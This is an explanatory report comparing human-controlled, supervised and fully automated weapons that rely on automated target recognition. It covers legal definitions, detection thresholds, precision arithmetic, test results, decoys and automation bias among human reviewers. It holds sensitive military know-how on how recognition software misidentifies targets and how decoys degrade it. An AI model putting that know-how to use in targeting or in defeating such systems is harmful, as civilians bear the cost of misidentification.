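# Human-Controlled and Fully Automated Weapons with Automated Sensing: Speed, Accuracy, Accountability and Escalation

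## The two arrangements and the steps of an attack

Automated sensing is software that detects, classifies and tracks possible targets in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Armed forces combine it with weapons in two basic ways. In a human-controlled arrangement, a person chooses each target and steers the vehicle or orders its attack. In a fully automated arrangement, the software finds the target and the vehicle attacks it without anyone choosing that specific target after launch or activation. A supervised arrangement lies between the two, with the system attacking on its own unless a person watching it intervenes in time.

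Automated attack is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar transmissions) and even landmines have fitted the usual definition of an autonomous weapon for decades. The use of autonomous weapons is now widening. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, lists the trends in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): AI in targeting, swarms, and a broader set of targets and situations, including the use of offensive loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Whether removing the person makes an attack better or worse depends on the measure, and the four that matter most here are speed, accuracy,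 accountability and the risk of escalation.

### From detection to assessment

Military planners describe an attack as a chain of steps. Lundgren and Wood use a common six-part version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A slightly finer division suits this comparison better, because software can classify possible targets without choosing which to attack, and a person can authorise an attack without having chosen what it hits.

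| Step | What happens | Human-controlled arrangement | Fully automated arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Something in the sensor data stands out from the background | Software | Software |
| Classify | The object receives a category, such as tank or radar | Software, with a person able to check | Software |
| Track | The system follows the object as it or the sensor moves | Software | Software |
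| Choose the target | One object becomes the object of attack | A person | Software, by matching the object to a target profile |
| Authorise | Someone with authority permits the use of force | A person, for this target | A person, at launch or activation, for every strike that may follow |
| Steer and strike | The vehicle or munition reaches the target and force follows | A person, or software once a person has designated the target | Software |
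| Assess | Someone or something checks what the strike hit | A person, often through the vehicle's own camera | Software, or a person later by other means, or nobody |

A target profile is the sensor pattern or object category that a weapon is set to treat as a target, such as a radar signature, a heat pattern, or the shape and speed of a type of vehicle. In the right-hand column, "choose" is shorthand for a process in which the software compares sensor readings with the profile and a match triggers the attack.

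Detection, classification and tracking look nearly the same in both arrangements because both use automated sensing. In either one, the software can mislabel a tractor as a tank. The arrangements differ at the choice of target, when a person in the human-controlled arrangement has a chance to notice the mistake.

A person appears in the authorisation row of both columns because, as the ICRC insists, a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The columns differ in how much that person knows. According to the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, the user in a fully automated attack does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike. The supervised arrangement also follows the right-hand column, except that a person can stop the attack between the choice of target and the strike if there is time.

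The order in which people and software act also matters. Lundgren and Wood consider software that tracks a target a person has already identified much less fraught than software that finds the target and then passes the tracking to a person. This is awkward for the human-controlled arrangement, where the person makes a real choice, but typically from candidates that software has already found.

### Flight, choice of target and release of force

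People use the phrase "autonomous drone" for at least three kinds of automation, and each can exist without the others.

A vehicle with automated flight can take off, follow a route and arrive over a battlefield with nobody at the controls, and still attack only what a person chose. The ICRC does not class such vehicles as autonomous weapons, because neither automated navigation nor "locking on" to a pre-defined target is enough to meet its definition. It considers a landmine a rudimentary autonomous weapon, even though a landmine never moves, because the presence or contact of a person or vehicle sets it off without anyone choosing the victim.

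Automated release of force means that a machine controls the moment of firing. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a self-aiming rifle: the shooter selects the target, and the rifle fires automatically when its aim is right. Conversely, software can nominate a target and leave a person to press the button. How much choice the person then has depends on how closely they look before pressing it.

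The two arrangements differ in whether software chooses the target. Lundgren and Wood endorse older advice to speak of autonomous functions rather than autonomous vehicles. The advice is sound, because calling a vehicle autonomous does not specify which of these three jobs its software does.

### Two definitions, and the loop

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised target profile. The weapon may be simple or complex, and it need not use AI.

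Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers both the supervised and the fully automated arrangement. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator." The change does not affect the meaning, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

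The directive contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition in, but the operator must still decide which targets to attack. A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A model of tank does not qualify, because it is a class whose members could be anywhere.

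Both definitions are broad, and Lundgren and Wood object that they group very different weapons together. Narrower definitions also have problems. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no such weapons and no plans for any. It has since replaced that wording. Lundgren and Wood also accept that no clear technical line divides "automated" from "autonomous", and they treat autonomy as a sliding scale. The broad definitions are adequate for comparing the two arrangements because they are based on the choice of target rather than the machine's sophistication.

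A second set of terms describes where a person stands relative to the weapon's decision cycle, or loop. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets without that supervision. These terms correspond roughly to the human-controlled, supervised and fully automated arrangements, but the distinctions between them blur in practice.

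The sources use "semi-autonomous" inconsistently. *Warfare* applies it to on-the-loop systems, while the directive applies it to weapons with a human in the loop. *Warfare* gives the self-aiming rifle as an on-the-loop example, but a person selects the rifle's target, so under the directive it would be semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop.

An off switch makes it harder to tell whether a human is on the loop. For example, a commander can turn on a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area, and can turn it off again. *Warfare* places the gun out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself once activated, and makes the same point about the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Both may allow human control, but people are far less able than the machines to monitor and react. Whether someone is really "on" the loop therefore depends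 on their workload and how many seconds they have to react, as well as on the system's design.

Some weapons have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, which makes the terms even less clear because the label can change with a setting. The terms are also unclear when an operator selects a formation of tanks, because software may choose which tank the munition hits even though a human remains in the loop by the directive's standard.

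Officials can exploit this looseness, deliberately or not. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, US targeting doctrine revised that April envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply does not specify which decisions are critical. It also concerns AI, and an automatic gun can select targets by fixed rules without using AI.

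### Five systems on the scale

Examples of weapons make the definitions easier to judge. The five below are ordered from most to least human choice of target, although the first three differ less than they appear to.

In a crewed fighter with fused sensor data, software merges readings from radar, infrared and other sensors into one picture, so the pilot sees a single labelled object instead of several raw signals. This arrangement is human-controlled because the pilot chooses the target and fires, but the pilot may rely on automated sensing as heavily as a person on the ground does.

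The operator of a **remotely piloted drone** sits elsewhere, but a person still chooses the target, so the drone belongs beside the fighter on the scale. Unlike the fighter, it depends on a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection through which a person views the drone's sensor feed and commands it. The US Department of Defense lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of weapon failure, and this kind of drone is exposed to both.

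In a drone with last-stage guidance, a person designates the target and software steers the drone for the final seconds. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon counts such a drone as an autonomous weapon, because the software only pursues a target that somebody chose. The distinction is less clear for munitions that lock on after launch. The Pentagon's directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. This doesn't guarantee that the munition will pursue a target a person chose. If another vehicle drives into view as the seeker switches on, the munition may pursue that vehicle instead.

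**A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode** detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. A crew member can cancel the attack, so the arrangement is supervised. The ICRC includes close-in guns among the autonomous weapons already in use, and says that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against fast or massed attack from its extra senior review, provided they target objects.

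The user of a loitering weapon that seeks radars picks an area, a period and a target profile. The weapon circles, and dives when it senses a transmission that matches the profile. "Enemy radars of this type" is a class rather than a specific target group, so no operator has selected the target in the directive's sense. The arrangement is fully automated unless somebody watches through a link and can call off the dive. Other loitering munitions wait for an operator to pick the target, and those belong in the same category as the remotely piloted drone.

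A weapon's position on this scale does not show how dangerous it is to civilians. Military radars have distinctive signatures and are almost always lawful targets. A remotely piloted drone sent against pickup trucks may therefore put civilians at greater risk than an automated weapon that attacks radars, even though a person makes every choice in the drone's attack.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, places three main duties on anyone who attacks.

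- *Distinction*: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality*: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precaution*: attackers must take all feasible steps to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

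People must fulfil these duties in both arrangements, but at different times. An operator who chooses a target can judge one object, at one place, shortly before the strike. The ICRC argues that the user of a fully automated weapon must judge in advance every strike that could occur in the area and period in which the weapon is active, because it considers each attack to begin at activation. Others may consider an attack to begin when an object triggers the weapon, and the ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ.

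The difficulty of the advance judgment depends on the target. The law treats tanks, warships and military radars as military objectives by nature, and their status seldom changes between activation and strike. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. An hour later it may be carrying a family, and a target profile based on shape and heat signature cannot detect the change because both remain the same.

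### Measuring the two arrangements

*Speed* is the time an attack takes from detection to strike. Its value depends on the time budget, the interval between detecting a threat and the last moment at which acting on it still helps. A ship under missile attack has a very short time budget. A planned strike on a bridge may have days, so saving two seconds gains nothing.

*Accountability* asks whether some person can fairly answer for a wrongful attack. Where nobody can, philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap.

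*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether deliberate or accidental. Accidental escalation often begins with an unintended attack, meaning one that the responsible commander did not want and that resulted from error, malfunction or unforeseen behaviour.

People use *accuracy* for two abilities, and either can exist without the other. One is hitting the aim point, the object or spot at which the weapon is directed. The other is choosing a lawful target. The ICRC similarly separates a system's reliability in selecting a target from its accuracy in striking what it has identified. Of the four factors it says performance depends on, only the accuracy of the strike itself concerns the aim point. The others are whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how well the sensor detects the features in that profile, and how reliably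 the software and other components trigger the strike on that information.

One of the ICRC's cases shows why a single figure for accuracy can mislead. An automated weapon carries a target profile for the converted utility trucks that soldiers use, but civilians are fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A munition that hits the centre of a civilian truck's cab has struck its aim point exactly, but it has killed people whom no one was allowed to attack, and better steering would not have prevented their deaths.

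## How automated sensing finds and misidentifies targets

Recognition software that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one is usually working normally. The truck resembled the military vehicles in the software's training images closely enough to pass a threshold that someone set in advance. How often this happens depends on the software, the threshold, the conditions and the number of civilian trucks in the area.

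### From sensor data to a score

A sensor produces numbers, such as the brightness or warmth of each point in a camera or thermal image, or the strength of a radar echo. To build a recogniser, developers take a neural network, which is essentially a very long formula with millions of adjustable settings, and feed it images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. A training program repeatedly adjusts the settings until the formula's output comes close to the labels. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, compares this process to a child learning to tell cars apart. It adds that such software can process more data than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

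After training, the formula runs on new images and returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a score, usually between 0 and 1. A high score means that the contents of the box resemble the training examples of that category, not that the object is a lawful target. The score is also not a dependable probability that the category is correct. If a scene looks unlike the training images, tanks may make up far less than 90% of the objects labeled "tank" with a score of 0.9.

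The risk of misidentification also depends on the type of sensor. In Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?*, published in April 2024, the security analyst Zak Kallenborn says that matching readings to a target profile works fairly well for powerful radar signals, because a child walking down the street does not carry a radar. He considers weapons that rely on a camera alone much more prone to error.

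### The threshold and its two errors

The software reports an object only if its score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. That choice affects how often the software misses real targets and how often it raises false alarms. The *detection rate* is the share of real targets it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-targets it flags.

In practice, the scores for tanks and tractors overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A half-hidden tank may score 0.4 and an unusual tractor 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the tank and identifies the tractor as a tank. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the tank but lets in more tractors, while raising it to 0.7 excludes the tractor but misses more tanks. *CT-CFAR* (2025), a paper on radar detectors, describes the same trade-off between the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. Better sensors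 or better training can reduce the overlap, which moving the threshold leaves unchanged.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center tested software that spots small drones in thermal video. On the same footage, a small version of one detector missed 42% of the drones, and 37% of its detections were false. A larger version missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false. The researchers attribute the small version's lower miss rate to a more permissive setting rather than to better recognition. Which version is preferable depends on what follows a detection. A guard who checks each detection with binoculars might choose the small version, but nobody should connect it to a gun that fires at every detection.

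A developer who publishes only a detection rate can make a poor system look good. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) warns that this measure ignores false alarms and may overstate performance in noisy scenes. Published false-alarm rates also need careful reading, because some researchers count false alarms by image area and others per video frame. At 25 frames a second, even one false alarm per thousand frames means one every 40 seconds.

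### Precision depends on what else is in the scene

For anyone who must act on a flag, the most useful figure is precision, the share of flagged objects that really are targets. It follows from the two rates and the make-up of the scene:

precision = (detection rate × share of real targets) / (detection rate × share of real targets + false-alarm rate × share of non-targets)

Suppose a drone watches a road that carries 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its software detects 95% of military vehicles and mistakenly flags 2% of civilian ones. On average, it flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles and 19.6 of the 980 civilian vehicles. Of these 38.6 flags, 19 are correct, so precision is about 49%. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise "95% detection, 2% false alarms" even though about half of the system's flags are wrong.

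Now the same drone flies over an assembly area behind the front, where 80 of 100 vehicles are military. The software flags 76 of them and an average of 0.4 civilian vehicles. Precision rises above 99% with the same software.

| Assumed scene | Military vehicles | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 20 of 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
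| Assembly area | 80 of 100 | 95% | 2% | 76 | 0.4 | over 99% |
| Quieter sector | 2 of 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Road, stricter threshold | 20 of 1,000 | 70% | 0.2% | 14 | 2 | 88% |

If a stricter threshold cut false alarms to a tenth, as in the last row, the software would miss six military vehicles instead of one, and about one flag in eight would still be wrong. To reach 95% precision on this road without losing any detections, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, a twentieth of its starting value.

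Armed forces most need target-recognition software for searching large areas where targets are rare. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats a satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Only software can search that much material, but almost everything in it is a non-target, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

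The arithmetic also helps to explain an episode from 2007. Scientific American recounts that the British military hastily redesigned its Brimstone anti-tank missile for Afghanistan, for fear that it might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents. Nearly everything in view is a target when the missile is used against a column of tanks, but very little on an Afghan road was, so the risk of misidentification could rise without the missile getting any worse.

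### Test results, from radar images to military footage

Automatic target recognition is approaching the best possible results on the classic sets of test images, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). The survey covers work with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes gathered along a flight path. One of these sets, MSTAR, consists of radar images of vehicles, most of them military. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), five saved versions of one model averaged about 96% accuracy on it, ranging from just under 93% to just over 98%. The paper cautions that the best version's result may not hold on new data, even data from the same source. That version still confused two armoured troop carriers, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. Confusing these two would not endanger civilians,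 but a single accuracy figure counts that error the same as one that would.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), a European team from research institutes and defence companies, ran a much harder test in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They tested eight families of publicly available detectors, trained on public, largely civilian images, on unpublished military footage. The 3,316 frames came from 80 videos of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and self-propelled artillery, filmed at a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. Some frames showed snow or rain, and trees hid some of the objects.

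The team scored the detectors by average precision, which averages precision as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A detector that found everything with no false alarms would score 100%. A detection counted only if the overlap between the software's box and the true box was at least half of the total area they covered. The best detector scored 29.3%. By a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% on small objects filmed from the air, which is roughly an armed drone's view of the ground.

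These figures probably understate what a military system can do, and the 29% is not the share of vehicles the software found. The detectors had not been trained on military footage, and the team concludes that such training remains crucial. Some boxes also failed the overlap test only because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to a soldier who wants to know whether a tank is there.

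The test was easier than a battlefield in one respect, though. The team merged civilian and military vehicles into one class to suit detectors trained on civilian data, so a detector that labelled both a tank and a delivery van "vehicle" was right both times. The team acknowledges that a person would still have to judge whether the vehicle was a threat. The results therefore don't measure how well the software can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, which is a distinction an automated attack depends on.

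Militaries rarely publish accuracy figures for systems in service. The best-documented case is Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing imagery with AI, which began in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in early use in Somalia, but that during one live raid the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. According to press reports in 2024, Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It reportedly did worse outside the desert scenes that dominated its training data.

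Those figures are too old to represent the current system. The head of the US agency that runs Maven's image recognition told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%, which he attributed partly to better models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also adopted formal evaluation criteria and accredited its first two models. However, a shorter delay is a gain in speed, and outsiders can learn little about accuracy from accreditation without published error rates.

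*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, a group that campaigns for faster US adoption of AI, argues, contrary to the sceptics, that the technology for automated imagery analysis is mature and that institutions are behind. That may be true of software that sorts images for an analyst, which is useful if it draws attention to the right places, even when many of its detections are wrong. A weapon that attacks whatever it detects has to meet a far higher standard.

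### Weather, unfamiliar scenes, damage and decoys

Background and distance can greatly change a detector's accuracy. In the German thermal tests, the larger detector missed 12% of drones over water and 22% against the sky, but 68% over urban areas. In front of buildings, 11% of its detections were false, compared with about 1% over water, partly because it mistook aircraft for drones. When a drone was about as warm as its surroundings, the detector's miss rate rose from 38% to 65%. It also missed 70% of drones that covered less than 64 pixels. These conditions often occur together, so the researchers could not fully separate their effects.

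Unfamiliar footage can reduce accuracy even further, and a good result on one new collection does not guarantee a good result on another. When Lenhard and colleagues tested the same detector on a collection filmed from another drone and displayed in artificial colours, it missed almost every target, and 98% of its detections were false. On a third collection, only 3% of its detections were false, as low a share as on familiar footage, but it missed more targets.

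Changing the camera may be enough to make a detector perform worse. In one test, two thermal cameras recorded the same flights at the same sites. A detector trained on the first camera's footage scored 0.46 out of 1 on the second camera's footage, compared with 0.69 for a detector trained on the second camera's footage. Switching from the second camera to the first barely lowered the score.

One cause is that recognisers can learn shortcuts. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) points out that a model may rely on recording details, such as camera position, compression or lighting, instead of the features it is supposed to recognise. In the German tests, for example, the detector drew false boxes around letters and digits that the camera had printed onto the picture.

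Retraining can fix some of this. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes US Army researchers, reports that detectors trained with coarsely labelled images from new areas scored 4 to 23% higher than detectors trained only on the old area. But retraining requires images of the new area and time to use them, and an army may have neither in the first days of a war. It can also make detection worse on other kinds of footage. When Liezenga and colleagues trained their best detector further on drone footage of Chinese cities, its score on military footage from the air rose from 18.7% to 25.8%, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 29.7% to 21.9%.

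Manufacturers like to cite the amount of training data. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, examine a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that the frames would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours if played as film, and they ask whether this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside its targets. Running time is a rough measure, since the makers presumably chose the frames with care. Variety matters more than volume, as in the German tests, where the smallest training collection transferred best to the most varied footage.

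Damage to a vehicle can cause software to miss a real target or select a false one. A tank that has lost its turret or lies on its side may no longer resemble the training images, so the software misses it even if its crew can still fight. A burnt-out tank may keep its outline and attract a second strike while medics or civilians stand beside it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes soldiers at a US base in 2020 using a program that searched satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. That was the right choice on a training ground, but the program had recognised the tank by its shape, which does not show whether a tank still works.

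An enemy can deliberately exploit the same weakness with decoys. In the assembly area with 80 military and 20 civilian vehicles, suppose the enemy adds 80 dummies that the software flags as often as real military vehicles. The software now flags 76 real military vehicles and 76 dummies, and precision drops from over 99% to 50%. Attacking a dummy wastes a munition, may give away the attacker's position, and endangers any civilians nearby. Camouflage instead lowers the detection rate. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that if a weapon keeps updating itself in the field, an enemy could use such deception to corrupt what it learns.

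Some deceptions that fool software would not fool a person. Kallenborn notes that tiny alterations to a picture have led neural networks to confuse an aircraft with a dog. None of the tests above included decoys or an opponent trying to defeat the software, so their figures were measured under easier conditions than those on a battlefield.

### What a sensor may not reveal

Some of the facts that make an attack lawful or unlawful leave little trace in sensor data. The law protects fighters who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. In a thermal image, a person lying still may be wounded, asleep, hiding or taking aim. From far away, raised hands or a white cloth cover only a few pixels. Even in a sharp image, the software will report a surrender only if its developers gave it a category for surrender and trained it on enough examples.

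Better cameras would help with that problem, but they would not show whether someone is a civilian or what that person intends to do, because the images can be identical either way. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. A car speeding towards a checkpoint may carry a bomb or a woman in labour.

Armed forces sometimes try to infer whether someone is a fighter from data other than images. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli database known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. It reportedly gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Scientific American reports that the Israeli military has said it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives". Whatever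 Lavender's exact role, a score of this kind can wrongly flag many civilians, as image recognition can, because civilians far outnumber fighters in most populations and some fit the same patterns. Families who flee a bombardment, for example, also change address often.

### The same false alarm in each arrangement

Wood and colleagues observe that software for intelligence analysis and software for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistakes, but they differ in how consequential their outputs are. The same applies to human-controlled and fully automated weapons, because a false alarm has no physical effect until a person or a system acts on it.

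In a human-controlled system, an operator can catch a false alarm before it leads to a strike. According to CSIS, Maven puts a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen, and people review the software's labels before anyone orders a strike. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, the operator would receive about 39 flags and would have to reject about half of them. A tired or hurried operator might not do so.

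In a fully automated system, the flag triggers the attack. If a loitering weapon with the same software dives at the first match on that road, and the vehicles pass in random order, the odds that it hits a civilian vehicle are slightly worse than even. Over the assembly area, the odds are about one in 190.

For this reason, the threshold should be lower when a person checks the detections than when the weapon is fully automated. A false alarm then takes up some of the operator's attention, while a missed target may lead to deaths. A fully automated weapon needs a high threshold because no one checks for false alarms, and it will therefore miss more real targets. On the assumed road, the weapon finds 14 military vehicles at the higher threshold instead of 19, and still makes two attacks on civilians.

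## What a human decision adds to accuracy and how it fails

A person who checks the software's flags before a strike acts as a second filter. Its value depends on how many false flags the person rejects and how many correct ones they wrongly reject.

### Two filters in a row

On the road with 1,000 vehicles, the software correctly flagged 19 military vehicles and falsely flagged 19.6 civilian ones, for a precision of 49%. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 80% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones. About 17 military and 4 civilian vehicles remain flagged, and precision rises to 81%. A hurried reviewer who rejects 10% of the false flags and none of the correct ones leaves 19 military and nearly 18 civilian vehicles flagged, so precision reaches only 52%, even though there is a human in the loop in both cases.

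Odds make the reviewer's contribution easier to see. Before review, there are 19 correct flags for every 19.6 false ones, or odds of 0.97. Review multiplies those odds by a ratio:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of correct flags approved / share of false flags approved)

The careful reviewer's ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, and the hurried reviewer's is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. A ratio of 1 would mean the review adds nothing. Precision of 95% on this road would require a ratio of almost 20. To reach that ratio, a reviewer who still approved 90% of the correct flags would have to reject more than 95% of the false ones.

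| Assumed scene and reviewer | Correct flags approved | False flags approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, no reviewer | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Road, hurried reviewer | 19 | 17.6 | 52% |
| Road, careful reviewer | 17.1 | 3.9 | 81% |
| Road, stricter threshold and careful reviewer | 12.6 | 0.4 | 97% |
| Quieter sector, careful reviewer | 1.7 | 4.0 | 30% |
| Assembly area, careful reviewer | 68.4 | 0.1 | over 99% |

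The scene affects the reviewer's accuracy as much as it did the software's. In the quieter sector, where 2 of 1,000 vehicles are military, even the careful reviewer approves more than two civilian vehicles for every military one. Over the assembly area, the software makes almost no false flags, so on average the reviewer prevents a third of one mistaken attack and rejects nearly eight real targets. A commander may still consider this worthwhile, because the army can look for the eight vehicles again but cannot undo a mistaken killing.

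### When the reviewer sees what the software saw

The 80% in this example is right only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is rarely true. The reviewer sees only the civilian vehicles that looked enough like military ones to pass the threshold, and often sees them in the same video the software analyzed. Someone who can reject 80% of civilian vehicles picked at random will do worse on these.

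Suppose that 12 of the 19.6 false flags are civilian trucks of the same make as the army's, and the rest are tractors and other things a person easily recognises. The reviewer rejects only 10% of the trucks but 90% of the rest. The reviewer therefore approves nearly 12 civilian vehicles instead of 4, and precision is 60% instead of 81%.

A second reviewer at the same screen barely helps. If a strike needs both approvals and both people have the same trouble with trucks, precision rises only to 61%, while the number of real targets approved falls from 17 to about 15. Two careful reviewers whose errors were independent would reach 95% precision. The difference comes entirely from information that the second reviewer has and the first lacks, such as a view from another angle, an intercepted radio call, or a report from someone near the road.

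Reviewers also cannot judge options that the software never shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" in which software discards the alternatives early and presents a single best target, so the commander approves a target rather than choosing one. Better judgment at the last step does not fix this, because the commander has nothing to compare the target with.

### Automation bias and loss of attention

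Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates it into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine.

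Wrong automated suggestions can mislead even specialists doing familiar work. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

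More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Over the assembly area, where only about one flag in 190 is false, a reviewer could approve flags for a whole shift without seeing an error, and would have little reason to check the next one carefully.

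Monitoring a supervised weapon is harder still, because the person must notice when the system goes wrong, understand why and stop it. People who only watch lose track of the situation and get less practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over. Tiredness adds to these problems. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* reports a test of automatic target cueing, in which software points out possible undersea threats. The cues kept detection from getting worse when people were tired, but did not improve it when they were alert. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms, which is a problem for a supervisor who has to catch false alarms.

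### Experiments on people who approve targets

Writers on military AI long assumed automation bias rather than measuring it. The largest experiment on the subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and randomised whether the advice was right.

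People became more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice as their knowledge of AI increased, and then less likely. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate their understanding. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right, so the experiment shows reliance on AI more clearly than over-reliance.

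In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier survey. When participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the civilians in 18%. (As shares of all such rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures are 3.9% and 9.0%.) The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser who had undergone extensive testing as for one still in training, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

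Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than bias. But the 45% appears to include people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it, since the number of rounds counted matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study, comes closest to testing real strike approval. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a targeting system in actual use. It reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky co-authored. It reports that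 participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, but that this gap disappeared when they received more detail.

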